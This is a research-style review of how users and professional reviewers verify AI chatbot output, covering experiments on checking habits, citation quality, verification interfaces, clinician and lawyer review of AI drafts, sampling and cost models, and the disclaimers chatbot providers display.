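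One question was which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, which passed the test in a more famous study five years later.

People relied heavily on the chatbot even though they had a search button. The odds that they answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. If everyone had checked successfully, the chatbot's accuracy would have made no difference to theirs. The experiment had no group without web search, so it can't show how much the button reduced reliance.

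#### Checking as a habit

The logs show that most participants checked either all six questions or none. Of these, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, though this could be just the page of search results, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 checked some questions but not others. But when asked how they had decided what to trust, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong.

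Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened another page. If they had checked mainly when something sounded wrong, they should have checked more of the wrong answers. They were more likely to open an ordinary web page when they thought the question would be hard for a chatbot, but that belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether people looked at ordinary web pages, with more trusting people checking less. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an existing attitude that drives the decision to verify, but they measured it after the task, when people who checked had already seen other sources contradict the chatbot. Checking could have lowered their trust, so the result is not good evidence that trust causes people to check less. Pyae's survey found no link between trust and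 checking, but it asked people how often they check instead of recording it, so the logs from Yazan and colleagues are better evidence that trusting users check less.

The experiment may also understate how much checking depends on the situation. All six questions were difficult trivia with the same small payment and the same search button, so the experiment could not detect people who would check a drug dose but not a film title.

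#### Why searching did not help

People who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues looked for topics on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's wrong answer. A participant who searched for the mirror test could easily find a page about elephants and take it as confirmation. Searching should work better on questions where most pages have the right answer.

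People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest this as an alternative way to verify answers. The evidence for that advice is weak, because participants did no better on the questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. People who use several AI tools may already be more accurate for other reasons. A second chatbot could also repeat the first one's error, particularly if both read the same web pages.

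Hardly any participants checked answers by following the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. When participants wanted to verify an answer, they used a search engine. That may be sensible, since an independent search can find evidence against the answer, while a chatbot's links usually lead to pages that support it.

### Friendly and conversational chatbots

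A chatbot's manner can affect how much people believe it, even when the facts are the same. In an experiment with 477 people, Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, compared two versions of an AI health assistant that gave false information, one much more conversational than the other. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People found the conversational version more credible. Liao and Sundar think this is because a chatty style suppresses the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make human judgements.

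Yazan and colleagues also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. Warmth had no significant effect on agreement across all answers or on accuracy, and no detectable effect on whether people checked.

Degachi and colleagues hoped that a chatbot's tone could increase checking. Their chatbot gave the same facts about coffee either in a friendly style, with jokes and emojis, or in a scientific one, with statistics and technical terms. One of its three replies contained an error, and the linked pages had the correct information. Participants with the friendly version opened source pages more times in total, but they did not open a larger number of different links. The two groups were about equally accurate and agreed with the chatbot about equally often.

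The increase in page views may not be real. Four of the 57 participants opened source pages more than 20 times each, and the statistical analysis tested many combinations of persona, health literacy and attitude to AI on this small group. Together, the three experiments give some reason to worry that a warm tone makes false answers more persuasive, and very little evidence that it would get people to check them.

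### When the citation itself is bad

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were better than many that people encounter in practice. In two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages did not support 11% of the statements checked in one audit and about 43% in the other. A reader who opens one of those pages may waste several minutes looking for a statement that isn't there.

Readers also learn less than they might expect from finding that a statement is missing from its source, because Agnoli and colleagues found no link between support and accuracy. If that holds more widely, readers can open the cited page to check whether it supports the answer, but they would need an independent source to check whether the answer is true.

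Having plenty of citations is not a sign of accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models' answers to news questions:

| Model | Answers with at least one link | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Across all six models, the rank correlation between citing sources and accuracy was 0.31 and not significant. Six models are far too few to rule out a connection, but the two in the table show that a reader can't pick the more accurate chatbot by counting links.

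Some citations lead to machine-written pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. Of the 2,848 answers, 91.2% had citations in the text, with an average of nine each. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reports that an AI-text detector classed about 16% of the different sources in this audit as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and a machine-written page can be accurate. But the page may also contain the same error as the model that cites it, and a reader who checks the citation will then find the error apparently confirmed.

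People seem to give AI answers credit for having citations without looking at them. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post on trust in AI, describes research by Li and Aral in which links and references made people trust AI-generated content more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. This fits the rise in confidence that Kim and colleagues measured among people who mostly didn't click. A participant in the coffee study said they were satisfied because the chatbot had provided links, but added, "I did not double check it."

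### Making checks quicker and more reliable

By the earlier rule, a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > C. A designer can therefore make checking more worthwhile by lowering C, the effort it takes, or raising d, the chance that it finds an error. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened sources spent about a minute longer on the question, and opening them corrected at most 37% of the wrong answers.

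With those figures, and an error that would waste an hour, a reader should check whenever the chance of an error is above 4.5%. A design that cut the check to ten seconds would lower this cut-off to 0.75%, and one that left the time unchanged but raised the success rate to 80% would lower it to 2.1%.

#### Quoted excerpts

Showing the relevant passage beside the claim saves the reader from searching a whole page for it. Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees several designs for displaying sources. The interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links and wanted to see exactly which statement each excerpt supported. They also preferred a panel that unfolds within the conversation to a pop-up window.

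Showing excerpts could also reveal that an instruction has no source, which a list of links hides. An interface that had to quote a passage for each instruction would have had nothing to quote for the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. This works only if the software leaves the space empty instead of quoting the closest passage on the same topic. A quoted sentence may also seem to support a claim only because the excerpt leaves out the qualification that follows it.

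The interviews show what people like, but eight people are too few to establish whether excerpts help anyone catch more errors. Readers may also treat an excerpt as proof that someone has already checked the claim and look no further, as some did with the diagrams in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment.

#### Links from each claim to its evidence

SymGen, a prototype by researchers at MIT, links individual words and numbers to the data behind them. The user supplies structured data, such as a table of statistics from a basketball game. Instead of writing a player's score, the model writes a reference to a cell in the table, and ordinary software copies in the value. A reader can point at the number in the finished text and see which cell it came from.

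SymGen copies each value from a data cell, which prevents the model from mistyping or inventing it. The model can still refer to the wrong cell, for example by giving one player's points to another, so the reader has to check that the cell matches the sentence. In a user study, people validated text about 20% faster with SymGen than with standard methods. That helps someone who checks reports all day, but it would lower the 4.5% cut-off only to about 3.6%, which is unlikely to make someone who never checks start doing so. SymGen also needs structured data, so it can't help readers check answers to open questions about health or history in this way.

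#### Buttons that check an answer

Liao and Sundar tested a tool for checking whether evidence backed the health assistant's answer. One group had no such tool, a second saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, a third could press a button to check, and a fourth had to press it before continuing. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of the participants who had the choice checked.

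That rate is much higher than the 1% of overviews in which people clicked a source. The situations are very different, since these participants knew they were helping to test a health assistant and sent it only one question. Still, a single prominent button takes less effort to use than nine links, so more people would plausibly use it.

People who chose to press the button may have been more doubtful to begin with. The required button is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. But the assistant's information was always false, so any loss of trust counted as a success. The experiment can't show whether people would have kept trusting a correct answer after checking it. A real button would also depend on an automatic claim checker, which would miss some errors and raise false alarms, as described earlier.

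Requiring a check gets everyone to press the button, at least at first. But it would also interrupt people on the many answers that are right, and they could start to disregard the checks, like the clinicians who accepted fewer reminders as the number grew. A developer could require the check only when a detector's score is high or the subject is risky. That would mean fewer interruptions, but it would let through errors that the detector misses.

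Making checks quicker does little for the 63 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who had a search button on every page and never opened an ordinary web page, because they would still have to decide to check. Showing evidence beside each claim might help some of them, since they could notice a mismatch while reading. Testing this would mean comparing visible excerpts with ordinary links, on both right and wrong answers, and measuring the errors people catch as well as their clicks.

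## How well do human reviewers catch errors before the output is used?

An organisation can make checking AI output part of someone's job instead of leaving readers to decide whether to check it. These reviewers have time set aside for the task and usually know the subject, but they still miss many errors. In one simulation, primary care doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty messages an AI had drafted for them to send to patients.

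### A review process, step by step

Take a clinic where a model drafts replies to patients' messages. A thorough review process might work like this:

1. Software logs every draft, together with the patient's message, the model version and any records the model used.
2. Staff choose which drafts to examine. They take drafts on risky subjects such as drug doses, a random sample of all drafts, and any draft that a patient or colleague has complained about.
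3. A reviewer compares each chosen draft with evidence, such as the patient's record or a treatment guideline. Reading the draft alone would only show whether it sounds right.
4. The reviewer corrects the error, passes a doubtful case to a specialist, or withdraws the message. If the message has already gone out, someone contacts the patient.
5. Staff search the log for similar errors. Developers change the prompt, the sources or the model, and add the case to the tests they run before the next update.

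In this clinic a doctor would also read every draft before sending it. The operator of a public chatbot can't review every answer in advance, so it can only check a sample afterwards. That is too late for the person who got a wrong answer, but it can help the operator stop the error from recurring.

The clinic needs all three ways of choosing drafts because they find different errors. Suppose the model writes 10,000 drafts a month and 200 are wrong, including 110 of the 1,000 drafts about drug doses. A sample of 150 dose drafts would contain about 16 errors, compared with three in 150 drafts chosen at random. But a manager who saw only the dose drafts would put the error rate at 11% instead of 2%, and would never learn about the 90 errors in other drafts. Complaints can reveal errors that both samples missed, but only if a user notices them, and patients seldom notice when a message leaves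 out advice.

### How many outputs to sample

If a share e of outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks include at least one wrong output is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer checks 150, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. That assumes the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 60% finds errors in 1.2% of outputs, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.988¹⁵⁰, or about 84%. The last row of the table uses the sensitivity of the doctors in the simulation.

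| Reviewer's sensitivity | Chance of finding an error in 150 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 149 |
| 60% | 84% | 249 |
| 33% | 63% | 448 |

If a reviewer checks 150 drafts and finds no errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of drafts are wrong, but only if the reviewer catches every error. For a reviewer who catches a third of errors, the limit rises to about 5.9%, or 590 wrong drafts a month.

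### Why reviewers accept wrong drafts

Automation bias is much older than chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide limited attention. A doctor who has just read 40 good drafts has some reason to give the next one less attention, which saves time on most drafts but lets the occasional bad one through.

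A draft can also appear to have been reviewed before anyone has read it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft to a patient with elbow pain. The draft ended with a line stating that a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message, although that person hadn't yet seen it. The physician edited the draft down to 59 words. If the physician had sent it unread, the patient would still have been told that it had been reviewed.

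#### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The researchers checked whether the doctors fixed these drafts before "sending" them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study.

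On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 doctors dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each draft, so a single hard case doesn't explain the result. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The doctors may have taken less care in a simulation than they would with their own patients. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty, and doctors might be less alert in a clinic where errors are rarer. The experiment also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it doesn't measure whether the drafts made the doctors' messages worse.

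#### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that did include a comparison group. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

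Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected.

All of these physicians had been taught that chatbots make mistakes, and they were free to ignore the recommendations. This general knowledge was evidently not enough to protect them, which fits the weak effects of general warnings. But the trial can't show how much the training helped, because everyone had received it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues also found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

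### Fabricated citations in court

Checking a legal citation should be much easier than checking a diagnosis. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and will nearly always find out whether it exists, while citing an invented one can lead to a fine or a suspension. By the earlier rule, p × d × L > C, the check is worthwhile even if a fabrication is unlikely. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recalls the best-known early failure, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

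Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

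The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. If that is right, the decline is not evidence that people have become more careful.

Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, as Hicks points out, so the total is not a count of failures by professionals, though it includes some. In a Georgia case that Charlotin lists, both a prosecutor and a judge had relied on fabricated case law. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that don't exist.

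In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent to the High Court that did not exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI response during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI, and a review policy that covers only chatbot drafts would have missed the error.

Output from specialist software also needs checking. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

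#### How common the problem is

The court database can't show how often review fails, because it contains only errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the rate directly in a dataset of millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), about 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before generative AI, and there was no recent spike in invalid ones.

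Human lawyers make so many citation errors that a few thousand invented ones could go unnoticed, and at that scale it is very hard to tell an invented case from a badly typed reference to a real one. Sobel and colleagues therefore don't conclude that hallucinated citations are harmless or rare, but their result does undercut the idea that lawyers checked their citations carefully before chatbots arrived. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

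#### Corrections that leave the error in place

Pointing out an error doesn't guarantee that someone will fix it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers who were caught citing fake cases submitted a corrected brief containing more fake cases.

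Software that looks up every citation in court records would catch an invented case, but not errors like those in the Delaware correction, where the cases were real but the descriptions were wrong. To catch those, a reviewer has to open the decision and compare it with the sentence in the brief.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte. Paoli (2025) writes that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte later refunded more than A$97,000, or 22%, of the contract's value of about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

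According to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*, Deloitte maintained that it had used AI only in early drafts and that human experts had reviewed the final content. It isn't publicly known what those experts checked. They may have judged the argument without looking up the references, as a senior person might naturally do with a colleague's report. This works when a human author has at least seen the works in the footnotes, but a language model can cite a work that doesn't exist.

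The references also looked complete. In an enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist questioned works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, including a 2021 book cited with its publisher and exact page numbers. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law whom Newsday (2025) also names, first spotted the errors. His knowledge of the field probably helped, but anyone with a library catalogue could have searched for the book.

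Deloitte published a revised version that disclosed the use of a language model. Fortune (2025) quotes its statement that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but readers could no longer assume that the references had shaped the findings.

An outside reader found the errors after publication, which is why the clinic's process includes user reports. Relying on readers to find errors works better for a public government report than for a message that only one patient sees.

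### Deciding before seeing the draft

A reviewer who has already reached a conclusion can compare the AI's answer with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested this with 70 American physicians working on diagnostic cases. One group consulted a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. Physicians in the other group wrote down their answers first, then showed them to the AI, which compared them with its own and commented on the differences.

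| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, without AI | 75% | – |
| AI consulted from the start | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |

The two AI groups did not differ significantly in overall score or time. But physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

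This is weak evidence against deciding first. The AI alone scored higher than either group, though not significantly, so physicians had more to gain by following it than resisting it. Deciding first should matter most when the AI is wrong, but Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors.

They also noticed a flaw that could affect real clinics. The AI received the physician's answers along with the case and was told to analyse the case independently before considering them, but transcripts suggested that it didn't. An AI given a physician's wrong answer may repeat it, and the physician could then take this as confirmation. Software could avoid this by giving the AI the case alone and adding the physician's answers afterwards.

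In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI disagreed with them, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

There were 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or about 65%. The outcome depended heavily on whether they thought a cited source supported the AI:

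| Physician right, AI wrong | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No source seemed to support the AI | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These numbers are small, and physicians who were already wavering may have been quicker to see support in a source. All participants answered first, so the study can't show how many more would have followed the AI if they hadn't. It does show that committing to a right answer gives little protection against a wrong one that appears to be supported by evidence.

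Deciding first is less practical for longer texts, because a doctor who writes a full reply before looking at the AI's draft no longer needs the draft. The doctor could instead note the two or three points that a good reply must contain, then read the draft. This would take less time and should also help the doctor catch omissions, because they would be looking for specific points, though none of these trials tested this approach.

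### Planted errors

Managers can measure a reviewer's sensitivity by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. They can then use that result to correct error rates estimated from ordinary sampling. If a reviewer finds errors in 1.2% of real drafts and catches 60% of the planted drafts, the true error rate is probably about 2%.

A precise measurement needs many planted errors. Catching 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity from 36% to 81%, and catching 60 out of 100 narrows that range to between 50% and 70%. The planted errors must also be about as hard to find as real ones for the estimate to be accurate, and someone has to make sure that none of them reaches a patient.

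Planted errors might also keep reviewers attentive by exposing them to errors more often. The best evidence is indirect and comes from an AI reviewer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one AI model check short briefs that another had written from companies' financial filings. When the reviewer was told the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. When it was told the drafter made errors only a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

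Lijo cautions that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It does isolate one cause of missed errors, because the reviewer's ability stayed the same and only its expectations changed. Human reviewers who expect error-free drafts could miss errors for the same reason, and planting errors would be one way to change that expectation. None of the clinical trials covered here tested whether reviewers catch more real errors when they know that others have been planted.

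### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Two reviewers as weak as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation would catch about 56%. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because experts often miss the same errors. Each reviewer may also be less careful because someone else is checking. The Georgia prosecutor's work, for example, also had a judge to review it.

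In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how many more errors different reviewers catch together than alone, though the reviewers were AI systems, not people. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93.

Litvak did not count false alarms, so the argument for combining reviewers may be weaker than this result suggests. Each additional system adds its own mistaken objections, and a person has to read them all. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

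### AI critics that help a human reviewer

A critic can direct a reviewer's attention without replacing the reviewer. A 2026 randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others were also told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and for each case they saw an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three models from different families.

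Physicians who had this help scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence that a flag can improve a professional's review of AI output. But the trial combined two kinds of help, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. Other models may also detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors that many models share.

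#### Critics and missing information

AI critics are much worse at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found this with AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In three audits the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors.

Fox and colleagues took correct notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then tested how often an AI critic with access to the transcript scored the flawed copy below the correct one. Across eight critic designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where chance is 0.5. Neither rewording the instructions nor taking several votes made the critics usable on omissions.

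The critic did better when the researchers had it list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. A more cautious version, which also names the missing fact, flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. If one note in five had an omission, about 60% of the first version's flags and 69% of the second's would be correct, but both versions would still miss most of the notes with omissions.

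People may not have the same blind spot. Fox and colleagues report that in a study by Biro's group, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This suggests having software check what is in the draft against the record while the doctor concentrates on what the draft should have included. But the doctors' overall detection rate was low, so they would also need something like the list of facts.

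### Limits on volume

Reviewers with too many drafts have to rush or skip some. Lijo models this by treating a check as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Say κ is five minutes and a reviewer has an hour. With 12 drafts, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and will catch 63% of the errors. With 24 drafts, there are two and a half minutes for each, and the share falls to 39%. Doubling the number of drafts therefore more than triples the number of errors that get through, because there are twice as many errors and the reviewer misses more of them.

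The formula is based on an assumption about how people search rather than on measurements. The closest experimental evidence is a study of pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which an AI suggested the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. In about 7% of 560 assessments, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

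That result comes from simple averages, without a statistical test, and the AI was reading images instead of writing text. Ancker and colleagues' finding that overloaded clinicians accepted fewer reminders is consistent with it. No trial here limited the number of AI drafts per reviewer and counted the errors that reviewers missed. Until one does, a manager could plant errors in drafts to find how many a team can review before they start catching a smaller share of the errors.

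### What review costs and when it cancels the gain

Lijo gives the example of two analysts who each use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. In a study that measured only time, the careless analyst would appear to have saved more time.

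AI saves time only if writing instructions, waiting, checking and fixing the output take less time in total than doing the task by hand. Checking alone can use up much of the gain. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, Lijo calculates that review time limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, even if every output is right. When experts also redo the work that fails, the speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. OpenAI had announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that excluded review time. A newer model would need less rework, but someone would still have to review its output.

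#### Replies to patients

AI drafts can save so little time that a modest amount of extra checking cancels the saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message. The 7% figure implies an average of nearly five minutes per message without a draft, and another 20 seconds of checking would bring the time back to that level.

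Other results are less favourable. C4TBH reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages and concluded that editing an AI draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The drafts often introduced errors and failed to ask the right follow-up questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real clinics used few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts had lightened their work.

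Errors that get past the reviewer also take time, usually somebody else's. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the number of extra errors per task to get a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

Suppose that 2% of message drafts contain an error, doctors miss two-thirds of those errors, and they would have made no such errors in their own replies. For every 100 messages, the drafts then save 2,000 seconds and about 1.33 errors get through. The drafts save time overall only if each of those errors takes less than 25 minutes to correct. One unnecessary appointment could take longer than that, and this calculation leaves out any harm to the patient.

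Review can be worthwhile even when it saves no time. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians who used GPT-4 took longer over patient-care decisions but made better ones.

#### How much checking is enough

Under Lijo's model, a reviewer should keep checking until the chance that an error remains is too small to justify another minute. If R is the time it takes to repair an error before release and c is the time it costs afterwards, checking pays only when the draft's error rate is above

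κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if they know that 10% are wrong, and about 4 minutes if they know that 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error. A better model therefore shortens review, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach readers until it is accurate enough to need no checking. Making errors quicker to find does reduce that number, because it lowers κ.

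In this model, reviewers who trust the drafts too much lose more time than they save. A reviewer who believes the drafts are ten times as accurate as they are saves about 12 minutes of checking on each one, but the extra errors that escape add so much time later that the total is 33.5 minutes longer.

An organisation that wants to stop checking must first show that its error rate is below the threshold. For a threshold of 0.85%, Lijo calculates that this takes 352 consecutive error-free drafts of the same kind of task, provided the audit finds every error. If the auditors catch only 60% of errors, they would need nearly 600 consecutive drafts with no detected errors for the same confidence.

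## What are users told today, and what does the law require?

Public chatbots usually give users a general warning, without marking particular passages or having a person review the answer. Most legal rules also concern disclosure. A few call for human review in particular settings, and hardly any set a standard of accuracy.

### Notices in chatbots

In May 2023, ChatGPT's interface carried a warning that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023) called this clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. The notice has since become shorter. Blanchard and colleagues quote the standard 2026 wording as "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

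Anthropic's notice for Claude also warns of mistakes and asks users to double-check responses. TechMagic's *AI patterns library*, an undated collection of interface designs, shows the notice under Claude's message, near buttons such as copy. Microsoft Copilot's notice sits below the text box, which TechMagic calls the most common position. TechMagic argues that people will notice a warning beside the copy button because they see it just as they are about to use the text. This is plausible, but none of the experiments on general warnings described earlier tested the same notice in different positions.

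Anthropic gives more useful advice on a help page, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* (August 2026 version). The page tells users not to rely on Claude as a "singular source of truth" and to open the sources Claude cites, because they may contain context that the answer leaves out. It also warns specifically about recent events and authoritative-looking quotations. These warnings resemble the descriptions of known failures that helped people in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, but those descriptions appeared beside the affected items, while users have to look for the help page.

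Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an undated example in a design guide, describes a similar Gemini notice, in which Google asks users to double-check responses. Google goes further in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 19 May, telling people not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial help. Google also discloses that human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. This review happens after users have received the responses, as with the sampling described in the previous section.

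Companies put their strongest warnings in their terms of service, which few people read. ConductAtlas, an archive of such documents, quotes Anthropic's warning that outputs may contain errors "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail". It summarizes OpenAI's terms as making users responsible for evaluating output before they rely on it. Microsoft was promoting Copilot for office work, but TechSpot found that the product's terms, updated in October 2025, described it as being for entertainment purposes only and advised against using it for important decisions.

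### Notices on Google's AI summaries

Google has changed the notice on its AI Overviews several times. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reports that the notice was a small "Check important info" in April 2025. By November, Google was testing a much larger one at the bottom of the overview that advised people to check information in multiple places.

Health searches had a separate disclaimer, which was easy to miss. A Guardian report from February 2026, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found no disclaimer on the medical advice that people saw first. To see one, they had to click "Show more" and scroll to the end of the longer answer. There, in smaller and lighter type, Google told them to consult a professional and added that "AI responses may include mistakes".

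Google did not deny this description, but a spokesperson said that overviews often include advice to seek medical attention in the text itself when appropriate. Tom Bishop, head of patient information at the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, wanted the disclaimer at the top and in the same type size as the advice. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher, told the newspaper that an immediate summary reassures people and discourages them from reading as far as the disclaimer.

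Common Sense Media's *Google Search* describes tests from May to July 2026 on accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Google generally displayed "AI can make mistakes", but the notice was still sometimes missing, for instance from an overview about an inquiry into Meta that the US Federal Trade Commission had supposedly announced that week. The commission had announced no such inquiry.

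### The rise and disappearance of Gemini's double-check button

Google did once offer a tool that marked particular statements. It introduced the tool in Bard, as Gemini was then called, with a pop-up explaining that the button used Google Search to assess the response, according to an article from The Verge reproduced in TechYes' *Google bard ai fact checking*. A help page from October 2024, *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, explains what the colours meant:

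| Marking | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to judge, or the statement was not meant as fact |

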